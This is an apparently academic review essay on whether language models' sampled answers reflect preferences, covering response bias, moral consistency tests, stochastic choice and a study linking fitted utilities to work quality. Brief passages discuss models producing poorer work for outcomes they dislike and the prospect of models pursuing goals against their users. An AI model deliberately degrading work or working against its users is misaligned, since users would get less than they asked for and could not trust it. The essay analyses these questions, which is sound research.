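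The models' self-reports varied more without a persona, averaging 14.7 with a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with standard deviations of 1.5 for the low persona and 2.6 for the high one. Some of this spread reflects differences between models, but DeepSeek V3.2 alone had a standard deviation of 6.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 0.9. The raters gave the same models' descriptions an average of only 2.2, so the models reported symptoms that their writing barely showed. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale could produce such self-reports without any underlying trait.

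Personas that differ in self-reports may make much the same choices. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told twelve models to be agreeable, which sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95). They also had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it a user's opposing opinion to see if it changed its answer. Studies of people led them to expect that agreeable models would change their answers more often, but the persona had almost no effect (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67). An analyst who wants to treat personas as preference types therefore has to measure their choices directly.

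### Are models consistent enough to group?

Models differ in their training, so each could plausibly have its own utilities. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested 39 models in October 2024 for the consistency that such utilities would require. The models rated five moral statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one that restricting individual autonomy is acceptable if it improves overall welfare.

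After one unconstrained round, each model went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 complete sets of answers. Every set in a round satisfied the same constraint. In one round, for example, twice the first answer plus the other four answers had to equal 12, so raising the first answer by one point meant lowering the others by two points in total. Other rounds changed these weights, or counted some answers down from 5 instead of up from 0.

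Such choices can contradict each other. If a model picks x when y would have cost no more, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. It contradicts itself if another choice, or a chain of choices, reveals that it strictly prefers y to x. Choices without such contradictions can always be described as maximising some utility function. Seror measured consistency with an index that equals 1 when there are no contradictions. A lower value shows how far the analyst has to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. At 0.5, a choice from a budget of 12 reveals only that the model likes the chosen answer at least as much as answers that would have cost 6 or less.

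Seror then compared each model with 1,000 simulated respondents that picked at random from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random respondents. Chance alone would give about two, so some of the seven are probably somewhat consistent. For the other 32, the test couldn't rule out random choice. The lowest index among the seven was 0.333. At that level, a choice counts as evidence only against answers that cost a third of the budget or less. The scores understate the models' consistency, because a model's preferred answer was often missing from the 100 on offer.

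The seven models' ideal answers, estimated from fitted utilities, were close to the middle of the scale, between about 2.2 and 3.1. Seror interprets this as neutrality, but noisy choices would also tend to average out near the middle. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 0 to every statement in the free round, yet its estimated ideals ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror suggests the free answers may reflect self-censorship, but it is at least as likely that the later choices were mostly noise.

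To group the seven models, Seror drew 20 rounds from each and looked for the largest set of models whose combined choices were consistent at the 0.333 level. Seror counted that set as one type, then repeated the procedure with the remaining models. Over 500 such draws, two models shared a type 24% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair. Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral reasoning.

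The grouping only weakly supports that conclusion. Every pair of models fell into different types in more than half of the draws. Seror acknowledges that two models can share a type while choosing quite differently, since their choices only have to fit some common utility function. We would need to know how often random respondents share a type before giving much weight to a figure of 24%. Splitting one model's answers in half and treating the halves as separate models would give an upper benchmark.

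Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which is a common problem. Because Seror drew new options each time, these models gave a random series of moral answers, and the test treated them as random. In a survey with a fixed list of options, the same habit would have looked like a perfectly consistent moral view.

### When a response habit forms the class

A model's tendency to agree with statements can be mistaken for a personality trait. Personality questionnaires contain forward items such as "I worry about things", where agreement indicates neuroticism, and reverse items such as "I keep my cool", where agreement indicates the opposite. Suppose one model answers 4 out of 5 to both items and another answers 2 to both. The first model looks more neurotic than the second on the forward item and less neurotic on the reverse item. Across both items, the models are equally neurotic and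 differ only in how readily they agree.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this into a test. They assume that an answer depends on a trait θ, a response bias b and some noise. If m is the midpoint of the scale, then a respondent's average answers are

forward items: θ + b

reverse items: 2m − θ + b

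The trait score is m plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias is half their sum minus m. In the example above, both models have a trait score of 3, and their biases are +1 and −1.

The same equations show whether respondents within a group differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the forward and reverse averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The correlation ρ between the averages is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. With enough items, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

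Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, these shares ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations among models were lower but all still positive.

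The correlations barely changed in a repeat analysis that used only reverse items without a negation, which suggests that the bias doesn't just come from models misreading negated sentences. Larger models weren't significantly less biased. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones, but still more biased than people.

These shares describe only the differences between models. If training had given every model the same real trait, bias would account for all of those differences. The result therefore undermines claims that one model is more neurotic than another, but is weaker evidence about what models have in common.

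Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often judge reliability by how strongly the answers to different items correlate. The researchers checked this on 29 questionnaires and tasks, most of them about willingness to take risks. Where all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' answers correlated strongly, at 0.61 on average. Where forward and reverse items were balanced, the correlation fell to about zero. The bias also affected tasks that asked for a choice between gambles, because a model may favour an option because of its label.

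Each model also kept roughly the same bias, in both direction and size, particularly within a single kind of questionnaire. Each item went to the model in a fresh call at a temperature of zero, so neither sampling noise nor copying of earlier answers can explain this pattern.

A latent class model would represent such a habit as preference types. Suppose the cautious option is always labelled A, and one group of sessions picks A 80% of the time while another picks it 20% of the time. These are the same numbers as in the ten-task example, so the fitted model would have a cautious type and an adventurous type, and more sessions would only make the analyst more confident in these types. If the cautious option were labelled B in half of each session's tasks, both groups would choose it 50% of the time.

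Zhicheng Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) distinguishes between repeating a test and giving a reworded version with the same meaning. A model that tends to agree with everything will pass both of these common reliability checks. This tendency only becomes visible when the test also includes statements with the opposite meaning. Lin's review cites work in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

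### Controls that separate a habit from a preference

The useful controls all change a task so that a habit and a preference lead to different answers.

| Change to the task | Answer under a response habit | Answer under a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the options | Stays in the same position | Follows the option |
| Swap the labels but keep the order | Follows the label | Follows the option |
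| Ask which outcome the model would rather prevent | Stays the same | Switches to the other option |
| Draw new options for every round | Looks random | Remains consistent |

The order of the options and their labels need separate checks, because a model may favour the label "A" wherever it appears. Lin also describes a study in which changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

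The third control is a reverse item, adapted here to choices between outcomes. It can catch habits that a model might have, such as picking whichever outcome sounds more dramatic, regardless of what the question asks. Mazeika and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues balanced the order of the options, but that doesn't remove a habit like this.

A researcher has to make these changes within each session, because an order that changes only between sessions can create false types. Meyer and colleagues reversed the answer scale on all items, but reliability still depended on the mix of forward and reverse items. They suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, which nobody has tested yet.

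Balancing the tasks isn't quite enough for a latent class analysis, because any habit of favoring a label or position is still in the data. If the statistical model has no term for labels, a session that always picks label A will look indifferent, and the analyst may report a type with weak preferences. Giving each class its own label and position terms avoids this, and a discrete mixture can let those terms vary separately from the utilities.

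Differences between models can remain after such adjustments. In *Machine individuality* (2026), Kriegmair and Wulff analysed models' ratings of words on 14 dimensions, including morality and emotional tone. They separated out both what the models agreed on and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. Each model's distinctive judgements of particular words still accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on the dimension, and formed patterns that carried over between dimensions. This is better evidence than personality scores would be that models evaluate things differently. But rating a word as pleasant isn't the same as choosing one outcome over another, and the researchers have not yet shown that these differences affect what the models do.

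## Whether a sampled answer is a preference

Suppose a language model picks A over B in 70% of fresh calls. Researchers who accept that number can still disagree about whether it describes a preference. The model might mildly prefer A, or firmly prefer it and sometimes make mistakes. It might be answering as several characters who disagree about which option is better, or it might have no preference beyond the one the question elicits.

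### Four readings of a 70% share

If the preference is graded, the 70% measures its strength. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) cites the economist Gerard Debreu's 1958 definition of utilities as numbers such that a respondent is more likely to choose a over b than c over d exactly when the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. In the logit formula with a scale of 1, a 70% share means a gap of 0.85. The best argument for this reading is that people choose less consistently as options get closer in value, just as they judge less consistently when lines are closer in length or lights are closer in brightness. Buchanan and Foster read language models this way when they treat token scores as utilities.

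The model may instead firmly prefer A and give the wrong answer 30% of the time. Birnbaum's true-and-error model treats people's choices this way, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a model's preferences alongside separate parameters for how it decides. The strongest evidence for this reading comes from easy comparisons. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students three times to choose between $4.90 for certain and $5.15 for certain, and none of them changed their answer. When the choice was between two gambles whose average payouts differed by 36 cents, 39% did. The students can't have cared much about 25 cents, so they were consistent because the comparison was easy. A 70% share could likewise reflect a hard comparison rather than a weak preference.

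A third possibility is that the answers come from several characters, each with its own preferences. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. It illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A model that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever having picked an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The case for this reading is strongest for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. If 70% of the people who might have written the text so far would choose A, the correct prediction is A with 70% probability.

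These characters are not quite preference types, because in a latent class model a session has its type before the first answer, whereas on this account the first answer helps determine which characters remain. The earlier chooser without types behaved the same way when it imitated a mixture by answering A more often after each A. A language model can fix its character in advance by writing the choice down, and Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue would likewise fix the object in the game.

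Finally, the 70% may reflect only how the question was worded. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose between a premium product and an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, an increase of 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest, 36%. People also respond to such cues, even though a gift card doesn't change the product, and we don't usually conclude that they have no preferences. Shanahan and colleagues come close to the view that answers reflect only the question, since they think the underlying simulator has no preferences of its own, though its characters can appear to have them.

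### What each reading predicts

Changing the temperature can't separate the readings if the model answers with a single token. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7 to 3 up to 49 to 9, so the share of A rises from 70% to 84%. The sampler uses only the scores, so the shift is the same whether the gap between them reflects a mild preference, a firm one, a forecast of what various characters would say, or a habit.

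Changing the temperature is more informative if the model writes an opening before it answers. Suppose a researcher saves many openings written at a temperature of 1, then halves the temperature for the answer alone. If the model has a graded preference that led it to choose A 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will now choose A 84% of the time. If each opening has already established a character, and 70% of those characters firmly prefer A, the share will stay at about 70%.

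Repeating the task from one saved opening gives a similar contrast. Two answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if the model has a 70/30 graded preference, or if it has a firm preference and makes independent errors 30% of the time. Answers from a single character with a firm preference would nearly always agree. If the opening doesn't determine the character, agreement would again be 58%, although in an ordinary session the model can read its first answer, so its second would nearly always match.

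If the listing order alone produced the answer, swapping the options would cut the share of answers choosing A to 30%. But swapping them can't show whether the answer comes from the wording.

If the model firmly prefers A and its other answers are errors, reasoning should correct them and move the share of A answers towards 100%. If the model instead settles on a character each time it reasons, the share can stay near 70% even though each reasoning text nearly determines the answer that follows. If the preference is graded, reasoning could move the share either way, because the model may think of something that widens the gap between the options or reverses it. Buchanan and Foster saw more consistent choices when models reasoned, which fits the error explanation, but the position bonus usually grew too.

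The last test makes the outcome depend on how well the model does some other task. A model that firmly prefers A might work harder to bring about A than to bring about B. With several characters, 70% would work harder for A and 30% for B, so their effects would partly cancel, leaving 40% of the effect a single character would show. The table assumes that any openings settle on characters with firm preferences.

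| Change | Graded preference | Firm preference with errors | Several characters | Product of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the temperature, one-token answer | 84% choose A | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Halve it for the answer only, after saved openings | 84% | 84% | About 70% | 84% |
| Swap the order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% if order decides |
| Repeat from one opening | Answers agree 58% of the time | 58% | Nearly 100% | 58% |
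| Allow reasoning | Unclear | Towards 100% | Can stay near 70% | Depends on the wording |
| Make A the reward for good work | Slightly better work | Better work | Better work on average, but less so | No effect |

A single choice frequency is consistent with every column of the table. Even several of these tests leave graded and error-prone preferences hard to tell apart. Changing the options is a better test. If the preference is graded, the share of answers choosing A falls smoothly from 70% through 50% as A gets steadily worse. If the preference is error-prone with a constant error rate, the share stays at 70% until the preference reverses, then drops to 30%. But if errors become more common as the options get closer in value, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume, the two interpretations lead to the same predictions and differ only in how they describe the noise.

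### Do people vary their choices on purpose?

Another explanation economists give for varying choices is that people want to mix their answers. In the main part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva gave the students ten choices between gambles and repeated each one three times, far apart and without warning. Ninety percent answered the same question differently at least once. Later the researchers repeated seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students in advance. Even then, 71% varied their answers, and 29% paid five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them.

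Repeating questions in a row was meant to rule out ordinary noise. Moods and passing tastes presumably don't change within a few seconds, and a student who has just weighed two gambles has no need to weigh them again. About 61% of the students varied their answers in both parts of the experiment in a way that, under these assumptions, only deliberate mixing could explain. In a questionnaire, most of those who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge.

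Hedging makes sense for someone who is unsure how to value a gamble. Suppose A is worth $10 on one way of valuing it and $6 on another, while B is worth $6 on the first and $10 on the second. A cautious person who goes by the worst case values each at $6, but a coin toss between them is worth about $8 either way. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, show that people who randomize for such reasons must sometimes violate regularity, which random utility models always obey. Regularity is the rule that adding an option to a menu never makes anyone more likely to choose one of the options already there.

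Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think that strength of preference explains most of the variation. In Agranov and Ortoleva's earlier experiment, nearly all the inconsistent answers came from questions labelled "hard", and the difference in utility seemed to add little beyond that label. But Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the hard questions partly because people in a pilot answered them slowly, and people are slow when options are close in value. The average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the label already captured most of the effect of utility.

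In their own first experiment, 103 people chose four times between the gambles in each of 37 pairs, with the repeats spread out. The researchers estimated each person's utilities from 20 other pairs. People were more consistent on pairs with larger utility gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across pairs. For each pair, participants then chose an urn whose four balls set the odds of getting each gamble. They chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, but the mix matched the proportions of their four earlier choices in only 15% of these.

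An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who wanted a 50–50 mix and tossed a mental coin each time would get exactly two of each only 37.5% of the time. Choosing at random in the proportions people actually asked for would produce a match in about 41% of cases. More tellingly, in the published counts, people had earlier chosen the same gamble all four times in 61% of the cases where they asked for a mix, compared with about 25% expected from random choice. A wish to mix therefore seems to explain little of the inconsistency when people don't expect to be asked again.

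Some people do mix when explicitly given the chance, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't dispute this. In their third experiment, participants took a free coin toss 11.9% of the time and a costly one 4.5% of the time. The simplest version of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' account also has trouble with a result in their data. When one gamble was better in every respect, only 4 of the 103 people were inconsistent, even though the utility gap was small. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment and report that task difficulty doesn't explain it. They find more mixing when prominent features of the gambles conflict, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes.

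### A random draw outside the network

The argument for deliberate mixing doesn't apply to fresh calls, because it assumes that noise stays fixed when a question is repeated immediately. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out a random utility model with new noise for every repeat, which is how a sampler works. A model with one fixed set of scores will vary its answers across consecutive calls, as most of the students did, without hedging.

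A network could still mix deliberately by setting its scores so that the sampler produces the target proportions, but it would need information about the temperature. Models also follow stated probabilities poorly unless they have a tool that supplies random numbers. A violation of regularity wouldn't establish that a network is mixing deliberately, because adding an option changes the prompt, and the new text could shift the scores for reasons unrelated to hedging.

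Within one conversation, a model is more like the students, because it can read its earlier answers and balance them with later ones. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less biased on questions that call for a random answer when they could see their earlier answers to the same question. Most of Foster's models were also less biased when they could see their earlier choices. But both tasks called for randomness, so neither result shows that a model prefers to mix its answers when it chooses between outcomes.

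Strength of preference applies more easily to language models, but it explains less about them than about people. The link between utility gaps and consistency is an empirical finding in people, but the softmax guarantees it in a model's one-token answer, so the test is again whether one set of utilities accounts for many pairs. Researchers could copy the design of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues by fitting utilities on some pairs and using them to predict how often a model will be inconsistent on others. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure doesn't test predictions of inconsistency.

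The noise in a language model's one-token answer also has a different source from the noise in people's choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute people's inconsistency to noisy calculation of values in the brain, while the model's noise comes only from the sampler. If the model gives A a 70% chance and the sampler draws B, the draw doesn't reflect an error in the network's calculation. In that setting, the error reading describes the sampler, and its "true preference" is the answer with the higher probability.

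### Do preferred outcomes improve a model's work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect anything besides choices. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and outcomes from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and at least 89% for every model and domain.

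The researchers then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The outcome for one text came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the outcome for the other came from the bottom third of the same domain. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without knowing which outcome each text was written for.

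If the models had worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won more often. Those texts won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. Of the 8,400 comparisons, 54% had no winner, so even at the top of the interval, texts for the preferred outcome would win only about three more comparisons per hundred than they lost.

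The same judges did detect changes in quality when the prompt changed in other ways.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a maximum effort, or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

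These results answer the objection that the tasks or judges were too insensitive. They also make a ceiling unlikely. The instruction to make an effort improved on a baseline prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital, so the models could have written better than they did at baseline. The models' own high-ranked outcomes did no better than that baseline (48.6%), but this doesn't show that a reward is useless, because the baseline already contained a good cause.

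Another objection is that the outcomes weren't different enough in utility. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable increase in the win rate as the utility gap grew. The win rate did reach 57.3% in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but the researchers attribute this to worse work for policies the models disliked. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays didn't help. Readers also suggested that the models could tell the offers were fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt had changed the writing, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' reasoning.

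That reply is only partly convincing. Developers probably train models to refuse to help with harmful outcomes like these, so the poorer texts may have been partial refusals. A model can resist helping with something harmful without believing that a sponsor will really pay. But if the models did write worse because of what winning would bring about, an outcome did guide their work. The study would then show that ordinary differences in utility don't motivate these models, but that a strong aversion might.

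The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, so an obedient model might have ignored the reward. And a model trained to help everyone equally well might do the same work whoever benefits, as a good translator would. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know how much the reward would improve people's writing under the same instructions. The researchers also measured the utilities at temperature zero, so the experiment can't show whether an outcome a model chooses 95% of the time motivates it more than one it chooses 70% of the time.

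A preference could also affect behaviour other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice and refusals are much closer to choices than translation quality is.

### Two senses of preference

In a behavioural sense, a preference is a pattern that predicts choices. If a model picks one option in 70% of samples, that share reflects a preference in this sense if it persists in new calls, when the options swap places and when the wording changes, and if the fitted utilities also predict shares on other pairs. High accuracy on held-out choices is good evidence of such a pattern, at least for questions in the same format. The pattern may still be narrow, since context can shift it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making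 in Large Language Models* fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of games, where the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself would earn.

In a stronger sense, a preference is a state inside the system that guides what it does, even in tasks where it isn't asked to choose. Behaviour can provide evidence of such a state. If the models had written better for outcomes they ranked highly, for example, that would have been evidence. More direct evidence comes from changing the state and seeing whether the system's actions change too.

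*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers calculated utilities from the model's choices between tasks, then looked for a direction in its internal activations that tracked them. Pushing the activations along this direction while the model read a task strongly affected which task it then completed. The direction also tracked changes in preference when the model took on an evil persona, and a version found in the default assistant could steer the choices of every persona tested. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the question alone produces the answer. It fits the idea of several characters quite well, if they share the machinery for evaluating options but evaluate them differently. But completing one of two tasks is not much more than choosing it, so the evidence would be stronger if the same intervention changed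 how hard the model worked.

A single sampled answer is weak evidence of a state that guides the model's behaviour, because the sampler can return B even when the network gives A a higher probability. Once the model continues, however, the answer can itself guide behaviour, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on the answer already in its context. An agent that happens to answer B may then buy B and explain why B was the better choice.

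Many practical conclusions need only the behavioural sense of "preference". If a model favours some nationalities when a user asks it to allocate aid, the allocation is unfair whether or not anything motivates it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the concern is a model pursuing those preferences unasked, but the preferences still matter when someone lets a model make the choice.

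The claim that a model has goals of its own, and might work against its users to achieve them, depends on the stronger sense of preference. Even then, the state might belong to a character the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a model can send emails or use other tools, it starts to matter less whether the model is acting for itself or playing a character that does.

Conclusions about welfare need at least as much evidence. If satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, then to say that a model is better off when it gets A, we would have to show that it desires A and doesn't merely name it when asked. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if these preferences don't motivate models, models may also lack the feelings that accompany motivation in people. Their result weakens the argument from coherent choices to welfare, but failing to find an effect on writing doesn't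 rule out feelings, nor would finding one have been enough to establish them, since a thermostat also has an internal state that guides what it does. If the 70% comes from several characters, giving the model A would satisfy some of them and frustrate the others.
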